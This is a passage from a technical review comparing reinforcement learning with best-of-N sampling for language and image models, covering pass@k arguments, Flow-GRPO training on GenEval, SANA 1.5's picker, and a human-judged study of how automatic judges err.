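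Longer training did not steadily add new solutions either. Wu and colleagues followed another RL run from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model and found that pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. On AIME 2025, it rose for a while, then finished below its starting value. The run used a different recipe from ProRL's, so it does not establish what ProRL's much longer training does, but it does show that a gain in reach partway through training may not last.

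### Learning from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues contrast RL with distillation, in which a model trains on answers from a stronger one. They compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. The distilled version solved clearly more problems than its base at every number of tries. Distillation gives a model complete solutions that it might never have written itself, whereas RL only provides feedback on which of the model's own attempts succeeded.

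The teacher was a much stronger model, so that comparison is weak evidence about the training methods themselves. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same base model on the same problems, once with supervised examples and once with RL. With 256 tries, the supervised model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the RL model solved fewer on four and more on two. On Minerva, the RL model led by 41% to 36% with one try, but the supervised model led by 67% to 55% with 256. The range of problems the base model could solve was therefore not a fixed limit, even when both methods used the same training problems.

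### When one gain causes another loss

If training reweighted each prompt's outputs separately and exactly, no success rate would fall and the curves would not cross. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the crossing by assuming that prompts share strategies. The model chooses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves prompt x with probability q_xj. The success rate on the prompt is then

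Σ_j w_j · q_xj

Idealised RL multiplies each strategy's weight w_j by exp(τ · f_j), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here f_j is the strategy's average success over all prompts, and τ grows during training.

Suppose 95% of the prompts can be solved only with strategy A and the other 5% only with strategy B. The base model uses A 10% of the time, B 2% of the time, and a useless strategy the rest of the time. By the time training has raised A to 90%, B has fallen to about 0.3%. B is rewarded when it works, but A is rewarded so much more often that B's share shrinks. In 128 tries, the trained model has a 30% chance of solving a prompt that needs B at least once, compared with 92% for the base model.

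Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some group of prompts, any rise in average pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. This loss makes the curves cross only if the hardest prompts also depend entirely on strategies whose average success is below the base model's. In Liu's simulations, the curves crossed in all 400 cases that met this condition and in none of the 400 that did not. The paper's subtitle, *Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price*, is broader than its theorem, because a model can concentrate on one strategy and lose nothing if that strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt.

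There is little evidence from real models. Liu looked at published scores for one RL-trained model with 7 billion parameters. On one benchmark, it led its base model by 14.9 percentage points with one try and 3.0 with 64, but trailed by 0.8 with 256. On another, the base model did not overtake it within 256 tries.

An image generator might similarly use the same strategy for different prompts. A tendency to draw two objects side by side would help with many prompts but hurt when one object should be above the other. Whether training strengthens such tendencies enough to make the curves cross depends on the prompts and on what else the model has learned.

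### What a gain on the first try consists of

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) looked more closely at improvements in pass@1 by comparing 20 public RL-trained models with their base models on physics and mathematics, with eight answers per problem. All the base models already wrote long chains of reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open.

Yang divided each improvement into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model does answer. Reach is the gain on problems where the base model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the base model's gain on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong. At limits of roughly 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. When the limit was high enough for the base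 models to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

Subtracting the cases that only the base model solved removes much of the effect of chance. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will miss it in all eight tries 43% of the time, so each model will appear to be the only one that can solve some problems. In the physics comparisons at a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang found 392 cases that only the RL-trained model had solved and 457 that only the base model had solved. Counting only the 392 would have made RL appear to produce a large gain.

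Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved. The base model got 56 more tries on 121 of them and solved 87. Another 22 stopped being RL-only successes when Yang generated new answers from both models, and in nine the answers differed only in how they were written, which left three. Yang read the answers to the other 23 problems without drawing new samples and found two that still counted as RL-only successes, bringing the total to five of the 144.

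Yang's definition of reach keeps the figure low. If the base model never got a problem right but left even one answer unfinished, Yang counts any gain on that problem as finishing or reliability instead of reach. Counting such problems as unsolved by the base model would raise the second ProRL model's reach to 6.7 points. Two of the five surviving successes also come from this model, which gives its developers' claim some support. Across all the recipes, however, Yang found almost no relation between training length and reach.

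Some researchers go further and suggest that RL mostly makes a model more confident in answers it already favours, which would make the reward unimportant. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this on three small language models by rewarding some for correct answers and others for answers the base model found probable. Rewarding correctness gave steadier gains, with the clearest advantage on hard competition problems. The reward therefore adds information that the base model's confidence does not contain. But a picker in best-of-N can use the same information, and these results cover only single answers, so they don't show that RL produces anything missing from the base model's samples.

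### What has to hold for images

The language result carries over to image generators only if the judge is accurate enough for large numbers of tries. Suppose a model always gets a certain prompt wrong, but the judge mistakenly accepts 1% of its images. After 128 tries, the prompt has a 72% chance of being counted as solved. These errors can favour either model. A base model that makes a wider variety of mistakes has more chances to make one the judge accepts, while an RL-tuned model may have learned to produce the kind of image the judge wrongly accepts. The judge's errors alone could produce an apparent crossing or an apparent gain in reach.

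A lucky guess can be a real success in image generation, whereas a correct number reached by invalid reasoning does not solve a mathematics problem. If a prompt asks for a dog to the left of a bench, a picture that shows this is correct however the model produced it. A generator that draws both objects and places the dog on the left or right at random succeeds half the time, and best-of-N can make full use of those successes. Base image models may therefore catch up after far fewer tries than language models do, at least on prompts with only a few possible arrangements.

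Some of the improvement that RL brings to language models comes from learning to answer before they run out of tokens, and the base model can recover much of it with a higher token limit. Diffusion models cannot improve this way because they complete a picture after a fixed number of steps. For images, a gain on the first try has to come from more frequent successes, new successes or a better fit to the judge's preferences.

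The prompts must also be hard enough to show a difference. Wu and colleagues point out that when a base model already solves nearly every question, few remain for RL to add. Many image prompts specify two or three objects, and a base model may get almost all of them right within a few dozen tries. If the base model and the RL-trained model could solve equally many of these prompts, that would be little evidence about harder ones. A useful test needs prompts on which the base model rarely succeeds. It also has to count both the prompts that only the RL-trained model solves and those that only the base model solves, then draw fresh samples for both groups.

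The amount and type of RL also matter. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training went on, while ProRL expanded what its model could solve on some puzzles after unusually long training on them. A public image model may have had much less training than either, and its reward may give partial credit for a nearly correct picture. A poorly chosen guidance scale for the base model could also make RL look better than it is. A result for one image model at one stage of training therefore cannot confirm or refute the language result in general.

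Finally, pass@k is a less complete measure for images than for mathematics because it ignores variety among correct outputs. Most of the mathematics problems have a single correct answer, so a model loses little of value when its answers become more alike. But many different pictures can satisfy a prompt for a cat on a roof. An image model could lose most of that variety without lowering its pass@k, as long as every set of k pictures still included a correct one.

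## GenEval scores from reinforcement learning and from best-of-N

GenEval uses a program to check images, so researchers can generate and score thousands of them, as they do with answers to mathematics problems. On this benchmark, reinforcement learning (RL) raised SD3.5-M's score from 0.63 to 0.95, while picking the best of 2,048 images raised the score of a different model, SANA 1.5, from 0.81 to 0.96. The similar final scores don't show that the two methods work equally well, because the base models differ and the program that graded the images had also helped to train both the RL-tuned model and the model that picked the best images.

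### How GenEval scores an image

GenEval has 553 test prompts of six types: one object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object in a given colour, two objects in a spatial relation, and two objects with a colour each. An object detector that recognises 80 kinds of everyday object puts a labelled box around each one it finds in the picture. For the prompt "a photo of a bench left of a bear", the picture passes only if the detector finds both objects and the bench's box is to the left of the bear's. When a prompt specifies colours, a second model classifies the colour of each detected object. The overall score is the average pass rate across the six types.

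GenEval checks images with an object detector, so a misshapen bear can pass, and a good one fails if the detector misses it. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt introduced the benchmark in *GenEval* (2023) and found that its verdicts agreed strongly with people's. They tested the image generators of the time and compared judgments of whether pictures fit their prompts, not how good they looked. A later framework, *DynEval* (2026), scores prompt fit and visual quality together because existing automatic evaluators often miss failures of either kind.

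### Flow-GRPO step by step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, turned this checker into a reward for SD3.5-M. Since the usual flow sampler is deterministic, they first had to make each step random:

x_next = x + [v + (σ²/2t) · (x + (1 − t) · v)] · Δt + σ · √|Δt| · ε

Here Δt = t_next − t is negative, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and σ sets the strength of that noise. The noisy image x is 1 − t times the clean picture plus t times the noise, and v points from the picture to the noise. So x + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in x. The added term removes a little of that noise, and the last term replaces it with new noise. With small enough steps, the images at each noise level have the same distribution as before.

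In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues set σ to 0.7 · √(t/(1 − t)), which gives about a quarter of the variance of the memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. The proof that training ends at an exactly reweighted base model assumes the memoryless schedule, so it does not cover Flow-GRPO.

For each training prompt, the model generates 24 images, using 10 steps instead of the 40 it uses in testing. Images made in 10 steps have shifted colours and blurred details, but they are good enough to compare with one another. The shorter schedule made training more than four times faster and led to the same final reward. With very little noise, the model explored few alternatives and improved slowly, but too much noise ruined the images, so they received no reward and training failed.

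The training reward is more generous than the test. On counting prompts it is

1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so four cups instead of five earn 0.8. On position and colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or colour is right as well.

GRPO then normalises each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose 6 of the 24 pictures have the bench on the left and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The correct pictures then get a normalised reward of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If only one picture is correct, it gets 4.8 and the others get −0.21. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) explain in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that this comparison within a group replaces the separate network that other RL methods train to estimate the expected reward.

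When all 24 pictures in a group have the bench on the wrong side, the rewards carry no signal about position. Partial credit helps little here, because if every picture shows one bench and one bear, they all earn the same partial reward, and the normalised rewards are the same as if they had earned nothing. But SD3.5-M gets 24% of position images right on average. At that rate, a group of 24 contains at least one correct picture 99.9% of the time, so on a typical position prompt the base model produces correct examples for RL to reinforce.

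The update then changes the probability of each denoising step. Let ρ be the step's probability density under the current network divided by its density under the network that drew the images, and let A be the image's normalised reward. Training maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For a good picture, the objective grows as the step becomes more likely, but only until ρ reaches 1 + δ. For a bad one, there is nothing more to gain once ρ has fallen to 1 − δ. This keeps one batch of pictures from changing the model too much.

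The last component is the KL penalty between the current network and the base model. Both take Gaussian steps with the same variance, so the divergence at each step is the squared distance between their velocities, multiplied by a known factor. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 for GenEval. Training without the penalty also reached a GenEval score of 0.95, but the images looked worse.

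### What Flow-GRPO improved

Most of the improvement came from position prompts, where accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and counting prompts, where it rose from 0.50 to 0.95. Bhatnagar later reproduced the published scores of the base and RL-tuned models to within 0.03.

On position prompts, accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99, which multiplies the odds of success by about 300, or by at least 200 allowing for rounding. If the success rate varies between prompts and the odds are multiplied by the same factor on every prompt, that factor must be larger still. On colour prompts, accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.92, which multiplies the odds by less than 3. Training also concentrated on position. Out of every 17 training prompts, 7 asked for a position, 5 for a count and only 1 for a single object's colour.

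Liu and colleagues generated these prompts with GenEval's own scripts, which fill fixed templates with random objects. They removed every test prompt from the training set, including versions that differed only in the order of the objects. The training prompts still used the same templates and list of objects as the test prompts.

To see how much depended on this overlap, they trained a model on 60 of the object types and tested it on the other 20. The overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, and accuracy on position prompts from 0.26 to 0.84. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects also improved on prompts for five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for left-right and similar relations rose from 0.28 to 0.54, while the texture score fell from 0.73 to 0.72. The model had learned something general about placing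 objects, but it was less reliable on prompts further from its training, such as those for five or six objects.

The second task was to draw a sign with a given text. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, all with the same template. The reward was

max(1 − edits/length, 0)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the drawn text into the requested one. RL raised the average from 0.59 to 0.92. Although Liu and colleagues call this figure accuracy, it is not the share of signs with the right text. If every sign had one wrong letter out of twelve, the average would also be 0.92, and no sign would be correct. This makes the text result hard to compare with pass@k, which counts only correct images.

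### Choosing among 2,048 images

In *SANA 1.5*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used extra computation when generating images, with a model of 4.8 billion parameters. They first looked at adding denoising steps, but an object that started in the wrong place stayed there, and the images stopped visibly improving after about 20 steps. Starting from new noise let the model attempt the image again, so they generated 2,048 images per prompt.

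They then needed a model to pick the best image. Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the same image differently from one run to the next, and both strongly favoured the first image when choosing among several. Xie and colleagues therefore trained their own model, VILA-Judge, starting from a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. They wrote 15,654 prompts in the style of GenEval, generated 160 images for each with another generator, Flux-Schnell, and used GenEval's program to label every image as right or wrong. VILA-Judge learned to predict those labels. It compares the 2,048 images two at a time, as in a tournament. An image it marks "yes" beats one it marks "no", and if both get the same answer, its confidence decides the winner.

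The table compares single images with selected ones, and adds the Flow-GRPO results, which always use a single image.

| Prompt type | SD3.5-M | SD3.5-M after Flow-GRPO | SANA 1.5 | SANA 1.5, best of 2,048 | SD1.5 | SD1.5 with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
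| Colour | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Two objects with colours | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), the oldest and weakest of the three models, places objects correctly only about once in 25 tries, but selecting among its images raised its accuracy on position prompts to 0.75. Selection only chooses from images the model has already generated, so SD1.5 must have produced an image that GenEval accepts for most of these prompts. With selection, SD1.5 also scored higher overall than SANA 1.5 did with a single image. Weak base models can therefore do much of what they seem unable to do, but they rarely succeed.

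Even with a picker choosing from 2,048 tries per prompt, SANA 1.5 failed on 13% of the prompts for two objects with colours, although it gets 65% of such images right on the first try. Either some of these prompts have success rates far below the average, or the picker failed to choose correct images, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The method required a great deal of computation. At the speed Xie and colleagues measured on an A100 processor, 2,048 images take about 2.2 hours, so drawing that many for each of the 553 prompts would take around 1,200 hours. The picker adds less than a fifth to the computation for each image. Xie and colleagues left efficiency to later work.

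### Best-of-N with the reward as the picker

One comparison does use the same base model for both methods. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another RL method, which brings SD3.5-M to 0.93 on GenEval. An appendix also plots best-of-N scores for SD3.5-M before RL training and for SD1.5, using the evaluation reward itself to select the best image. For both models, each doubling of N adds about the same amount to the score. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a single image from an RL-tuned model matches or exceeds best-of-N.

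Best-of-N here uses the reward to pick the best image without error, which makes the test generous to the base model. The comparison is therefore good evidence for RL within the plotted range of N, but not beyond it.

With a perfect picker, a prompt on which the base model has success rate p is usually unsolved when N is well below 1/p and usually solved when N is well above it. The straight line means that each doubling of N adds about the same number of solved prompts, so the base model's success rates must be spread widely, with about as many prompts between 1/16 and 1/8 as between 1/8 and 1/4. Such a curve has no natural point at which to level off before the ceiling, and a single image per prompt from the RL-tuned model may score higher than best-of-N at one N and lower at a larger N.

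Zhu and colleagues report an overall score of 0.93 for their own model, but the six category scores they list average 0.90. Partial credit in the overall score would explain the difference, though they do not mention any. If the best-of-N curves also include partial credit, they overstate how often an image is fully correct.

Zhu and colleagues write that RL has little to reinforce if the base model rarely produces a behaviour. For instance, their RL-tuned model struggled to draw convincing blue and green zebras, even though all the colours were about equally common in its training data. This fits their explanation, but they did not measure how often the base model draws such zebras, so the cause could be something else.

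### Why the scores do not settle the question

Xie and colleagues had already fine-tuned SANA 1.5 on 144,291 images that Flux-Schnell had generated and GenEval's program had accepted, so it was not a base model in the relevant sense. This fine-tuning, which resembles distillation in language models, raised its score from 0.72 to 0.81. The 0.96 score therefore reflects both selection and training on another model's successes. It does not show what best-of-2,048 would do for the model that scored 0.72, let alone for SD3.5-M.

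GenEval's program supplied the reward for Flow-GRPO and the training labels for VILA-Judge, and it also graded the resulting images. An RL-tuned model can learn to draw objects that the detector recognises easily, and a picker that imitates the detector can learn to prefer those images. Part of the rise in both scores may therefore come from images being easier to detect rather than more often correct. A user with a different picker, or with prompts very unlike GenEval's, might gain much less from best-of-N than they would expect from the 0.96 score.

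Near the top of the scale, the detector's mistakes are a large share of the remaining failures. *EPIC* (2026) presents a way of steering image generation without further training, and rechecks 227 of its images that GenEval had rejected. The language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) correct. Nobody checked those judgements by hand, and the audit did not look for wrong images that GenEval had accepted, so it does not give the benchmark's overall error rate. But it suggests that a model scoring 0.95 may have few real failures left to fix.

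In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the benchmark's age. A useful test needs prompts that are hard for the generator but easy for the judge. As generators improve, a fixed judge's verdicts drift away from people's. For current models, they found that GenEval's score can differ from human judgments by as much as 17.7 percentage points. The gap between 0.95 and 0.96 is one point, about as large as the standard error from having only 553 prompts. The rise from 0.63 to 0.95 is too large for drift of that size to explain, but it could be several points smaller or larger if people judged the images.

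An average also doesn't show which prompts a model can solve. SD3.5-M's accuracy of 0.24 on position prompts could mean that it succeeds on every such prompt 24% of the time. Then 17 draws with a perfect picker would be enough to reach 0.99, and RL would have saved the user 16 images. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on 24% of the prompts and never on the rest. Then more draws wouldn't help, and RL would have made the model able to solve prompts it never could before, about three quarters of the total. The published averages fit both cases, and the truth presumably lies somewhere between them.

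The same problem affects comparisons between RL methods. Zhu and colleagues list four versions of SD3.5-M trained on the GenEval reward with different methods. Their overall scores range from 0.91 to 0.95, but their accuracy on position prompts ranges from 0.78 to 0.99. A base model with a good picker could match one of these versions on average but still fall far behind it on the prompts that matter most for reach. Checking this requires comparing a base model with its own RL-tuned version prompt by prompt, using a judge not used in training or selection, as Bhatnagar did with human judges.

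## A measured exchange rate between RL-tuned and base images

Bhatnagar compared SD3.5-M with the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, a version of that model that Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward. When the best base image was always picked, it took about eight images from the base model to match one from the RL-tuned model. That figure is an average. Three or four base images are enough on most prompts, but even 32 are too few on position prompts. The study is a preprint by a single author at Bosch Research India. Claude, a language model, wrote most of the study's code, and Bhatnagar reviewed it.

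### Prompts, judges and a plan

Of the 398 test prompts, 258 use only objects that GenEval's detector can recognize, but in harder combinations than GenEval's, such as three books and four bottles, or a green laptop left of a pink pizza. None of these combinations appeared in the RL training. The other 140 prompts follow GenEval's six types but use objects its detector cannot recognize. Across both sets, 79 prompts specify a position.

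All 398 prompts use the sentence templates of GenEval and the RL training, which may favour the RL-tuned model. Bhatnagar notes that other researchers have found Flow-GRPO models to be less accurate on reworded prompts. The results therefore apply to short, formulaic requests, and RL's lead could be smaller on prompts that people write themselves.

Each model generated 32 images per prompt from the same 32 seeds. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it. The first, the detector judge, applies GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, a detector that played no part in the RL training. It still uses GenEval's colour classifier. The second is a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers separate questions about each object, count, colour and position. Both judges counted reliably up to five objects but not six or seven, so no prompt specifies more than five.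 A person checked 50 test images that both judges had accepted and found all 50 correct.

The picker, InternVL3.5-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family of vision-language models. It is not fully independent of the vision-language judge, because both contain a Qwen3 language model.

Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the base model's guidance scale, the picker, a budget of 16 draws and a single main test. The test was whether the best of 16 images from the base model matches one image from the RL-tuned model. Fixing these choices in advance keeps an author from trying several settings and reporting only the most striking result. But the plan is a time-stamped file in a private repository, so readers cannot check it.

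### Best-of-N with an imperfect picker

The pass@k formula assumes a perfect picker. With a real one, a correct image counts only if the picker ranks it above every other image in the draw. To allow for this, Bhatnagar sorts a prompt's n images by the picker's score. The image at rank j wins a random draw of N images if it is in the draw and none of the j − 1 images above it is. The probability of that is

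C(n − j, N − 1) / C(n, N)

and the sum of these probabilities over the correct images is the exact expected accuracy of best-of-N.

Suppose the picker scores four images, and they are wrong, correct, wrong and correct in order from highest score to lowest. Four images make six pairs. The top image wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one. Best-of-2 is therefore correct in two of the six pairs, or 33% of the time, although a random image would be correct half the time. A perfect picker would succeed in five of the six pairs.

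The exchange rate, which compares averages over all prompts, can be a fraction because Bhatnagar interpolates between whole numbers of draws.

A single base image is correct for 41.2% of the prompts and a single RL image for 68.0%, according to the two automatic judges. With a perfect picker, the base model needs 7.5 images per prompt to match one RL image, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 10.0. At the usual guidance scale of 4.5, it needs 7.2.

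The exchange rate can be high even when the gap between the models is small. On the 140 prompts with unfamiliar objects, the rate is 22.4, yet with 16 images the base model is only 1.4 percentage points short of the RL-tuned model's 92.8% with one image. Both models succeed on most of these prompts, and the base model's curve flattens as it nears 92.8%, so it needs many more images to gain the last point or two.

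With the real picker, the base model did not catch up with the RL-tuned model. The image picked from 16 base images was correct for 58.8% of the prompts, which is 9.3 points below a single RL image (interval 5.7 to 12.8 points). Doubling the draws to 32 added only 1.5 points. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of the prompts, so on about one prompt in six the picker chose a wrong image when a correct one was available.

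Better pickers helped only a little. Versions of the same model with 14 and 38 billion parameters left gaps of 6.2 and 8.4 points, and two pickers from other model families left gaps of more than 11. Bhatnagar also tried using the 16 draws for a search that starts new images from noise close to that of the best image so far. It gained 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The GenEval reward was also a poor picker. On the 258 prompts with familiar objects, it selected a correct image 43.2% of the time, against 46.0% for the vision-language picker and 67.0% for a perfect one. The reward would be a perfect picker if it were also used to grade the images, as the scores were in the work of Wang and Ying and of Zhu and colleagues. The 24-point gap between the reward and a perfect picker shows how much of that advantage can disappear when picking and grading use different judges.

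The same picker also raises the RL-tuned model's accuracy, from 68.0% to 77.8%, when it chooses among 16 of that model's images. With a perfect picker, the RL-tuned model stayed ahead of the base model at every equal number of draws up to 32.

The main result depends heavily on the judge. Best-of-16 is behind by 9.6 points with the detector judge alone, but ahead by 2.0 points with the vision-language judge alone, a lead that could be due to chance. Bhatnagar therefore asked people to judge the images.

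### What people found

Three people labelled images, and two of them, both vision-language model researchers, made nearly all the labels in the main comparisons. None of the three was an author, knew the study's hypothesis, or knew which model had generated each image. They checked each image against short statements taken from the prompt, such as "the laptop is green", and counted it as correct only if every statement was true.

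In the three checks described below, the two researchers gave the same verdict on 98 of 100, 130 of 133 and 122 of 123 images that both had labelled. But most images have only one label, and two colleagues from the same field may share habits of judgement that a larger panel would average out.

For each prompt in the first check, people judged a random RL image and the image that the picker had chosen from 16 base images. They found the RL image correct for 75.9% of prompts and the chosen base image correct for 70.4%, a gap of 5.5 points (interval 0.8 to 10.3). The verdicts differed on only 96 prompts, and the RL image was the correct one on 59 of those.

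Bhatnagar decided on this check after seeing the automatic judges disagree, and its result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The second check is stronger evidence because Bhatnagar wrote the plan before drawing the images. It found a gap of 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 11.1. It isn't fully independent of the first check, because it used the same prompts and drew from the same stored images, and 140 of the picker's 398 choices were the same pictures as before.

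The second check also included the picker with 38 billion parameters. People rated its choices only 2.3 points behind one RL image, with an interval from 7.0 behind to 2.5 ahead. Part of its improvement over the smaller picker may be luck, because the automatic judges rate it less than one point better when averaged over every possible set of 16 stored images.

### Prompts with and without a position

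The table gives the human-judged accuracy of the chosen base image minus that of one RL image, in percentage points. A negative number means the RL image was more accurate.

| How the base image was chosen | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 position prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B picker, 16 images, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8B picker, 16 images, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
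| 38B picker, 16 images | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Automatic judges, 8 images | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Automatic judges, 32 images | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 images | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

RL leads by at least 34 points on position prompts in every comparison, and the base model is never behind on the other prompts. Bhatnagar noticed this split in the first check and specified it in the plans for the later ones, so it is not just a pattern found by searching through the results.

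The third check tested the perfect picker, which chooses an image that both automatic judges accept. That choice is perfect only when the same judges do the grading. When people graded instead, the judges' choice among eight base images fell 9.3 points behind a single RL image. Most of the change came from the RL image's score, because the judges had been rejecting about one in six of the RL images that people called correct.

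In the second part of that check, a person looked through up to eight base images for each prompt and stopped at the first correct one. This is the most direct measure of what the base model draws because it uses no automatic judge. People found a correct base image for 79.1% of all prompts, the same as the share of single RL images they called correct. For prompts that don't specify a position, three base images were enough to match one RL image (76.2% against 75.9%). For position prompts, people found a correct image among eight base images 51.9% of the time, while a single RL image was correct 92.4% of the time.

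The search may have favoured the base model somewhat. A labeller who occasionally accepts a wrong image has up to eight chances to do so with a series of base images, but only one with the RL image. Most of these labels also came a day after the plan's deadline. A bias toward the base model cannot explain RL's lead on position prompts, but it could mean that the true number for the other prompts is somewhat higher than three.

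The search also shows how widely the base model's success rate varies among position prompts, which the GenEval averages could not show. The first base image was correct for 26.6% of these prompts. If every prompt had that success rate, at least one of eight images would be correct 92% of the time. If the base model always succeeded on some prompts and always failed on the rest, the figure would stay at 26.6%. The actual figure, 51.9%, is between the two, so success rates must differ greatly from prompt to prompt. For 38 of the 79 prompts, none of the eight images was correct, so no picker could have found a correct one. With many more draws, the base model solves some of these prompts.

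By the same human labels, RL multiplied the average odds of success by about 34 on position prompts and by about 1.6 on the others. Averaging over prompts blurs these ratios, but they are still very hard to reconcile with idealised reweighting, which would multiply the odds by a single constant factor. Flow-GRPO's training concentrated on position prompts, and the base model had a lot to learn about them, perhaps because its training captions rarely describe where things are. Bhatnagar takes this explanation from earlier work on spatial relations.

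RL does not lead on every hard type of prompt. Sixty prompts ask for two kinds of object with a number for each, such as four skateboards and two baseball bats. On these prompts, people judged 18.3% of the RL images correct, compared with 36.7% of the images the picker chose from 16 base images. The second check found the same difference of 18.3 points. Bhatnagar suggests that RL may do worse here because Flow-GRPO's counting prompts named only one kind of object, but did not test this.

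The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of prompts. In the first check, position prompts made up 19.8% of the set, so the average is

0.198 · (−36.7) + 0.802 · 2.2 = −5.5

If the results within each group stayed the same, best-of-16 would trail by about 17 points on a test set where half the prompts were position prompts, and lead by 2 points on a set with none. Position prompts make up 18.1% of GenEval, close to their share in this study.

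### How two automatic judges erred in opposite directions

People's labels show which images each automatic judge gets wrong. The percentages below are the shares that each judge accepted in the first check.

| Images, by people's verdict | Detector judge | Vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, picked from 16 base images | 78.9% | 95.0% |
| Correct, one RL image | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Wrong, picked from 16 base images | 13.6% | 34.7% |
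| Wrong, one RL image | 9.4% | 18.8% |

These rates account for the whole disagreement. If a share a of the images is really correct, a judge reports an accuracy of

a · (share of correct images accepted) + (1 − a) · (share of wrong images accepted)

For best-of-16, a is 0.704, so the detector judge's score is 0.704 · 0.789 + 0.296 · 0.136, or about 60%. For RL, a is 0.759, and the same formula gives about 70%. The true gap is 5.5 points, but the detector judge shows a gap of nearly 11. The vision-language judge scores both at about 77% and shows no gap.

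The detector judge rejects correct images from the base model more often than correct images from the RL model, mainly because of colours. On prompts that specify a colour, its acceptance rate for correct images is 21 percentage points lower for the base model than for the RL model. On other prompts, the gap is about 5 points. The judge uses the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward, so RL may have taught the model to draw colours that this classifier recognises easily.

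To test that explanation, Bhatnagar replaced the colour classifier with SigLIP, which others had trained separately. The difference on colour prompts fell from about 23 points to 21 on the images of the first check and to 13 on those of the second. So most of the difference remains with a classifier that shares nothing with the reward. The RL-tuned model may have learned clear, uniform colours that any such classifier identifies easily, but nobody has tested this. Object size does not explain the difference, since the RL-tuned model draws smaller objects on average than the base model.

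GenEval's own program has the same fault. On prompts with familiar objects, the official version and the version used as the training reward accepted 56–70% of the correct base images and 81–86% of the correct RL images. The gap between the two models was 10 to 17 points when scored by these programs, but 6 or 7 when scored by people. When a study uses GenEval to compare an RL-tuned model with best-of-N, a good part of RL's lead may come from the program's errors. These errors do not explain RL's lead on position prompts, which is just as clear in people's labels.

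The vision-language judge goes wrong because of how the base images were chosen. Another vision-language model picked each one from 16 candidates, so any remaining mistakes are usually ones that such models miss, such as a mouse lying inside a bowl when it should be beside it. The RL images did not go through any selection, so their mistakes are more ordinary and easier for the judge to detect. A judge can be very accurate on random images and still fail on images that a similar model has picked.

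Using a different vision-language judge did not solve this. A model from another family, Idefics3-8B, accepted 32.2% of the wrong base images and 17.7% of the wrong RL images. A model four times as large as the original judge accepted 33.1% and 14.6%. Making the original judge stricter did not help much. In the second check, with a much higher threshold, it still accepted 40.0% of the wrong base images and only 5.6% of the wrong RL images.

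Other researchers have found similar errors in comparisons that involve no RL. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) tested automatic judges on counting, using 2,280 images. Every combination of judge and method of use understated the difference that people saw between two image generators, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When the researchers compared a third generator, Z-Image, with FLUX.2-dev, all four combinations they tried reversed people's ranking of the two. Bhatnagar's vision-language judge also understated the difference that people saw, but the detector judge overstated it. No standard correction can turn an automatic score into a human one, because the size and direction of the error depend on which images are being compared.

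### Other models and a second task

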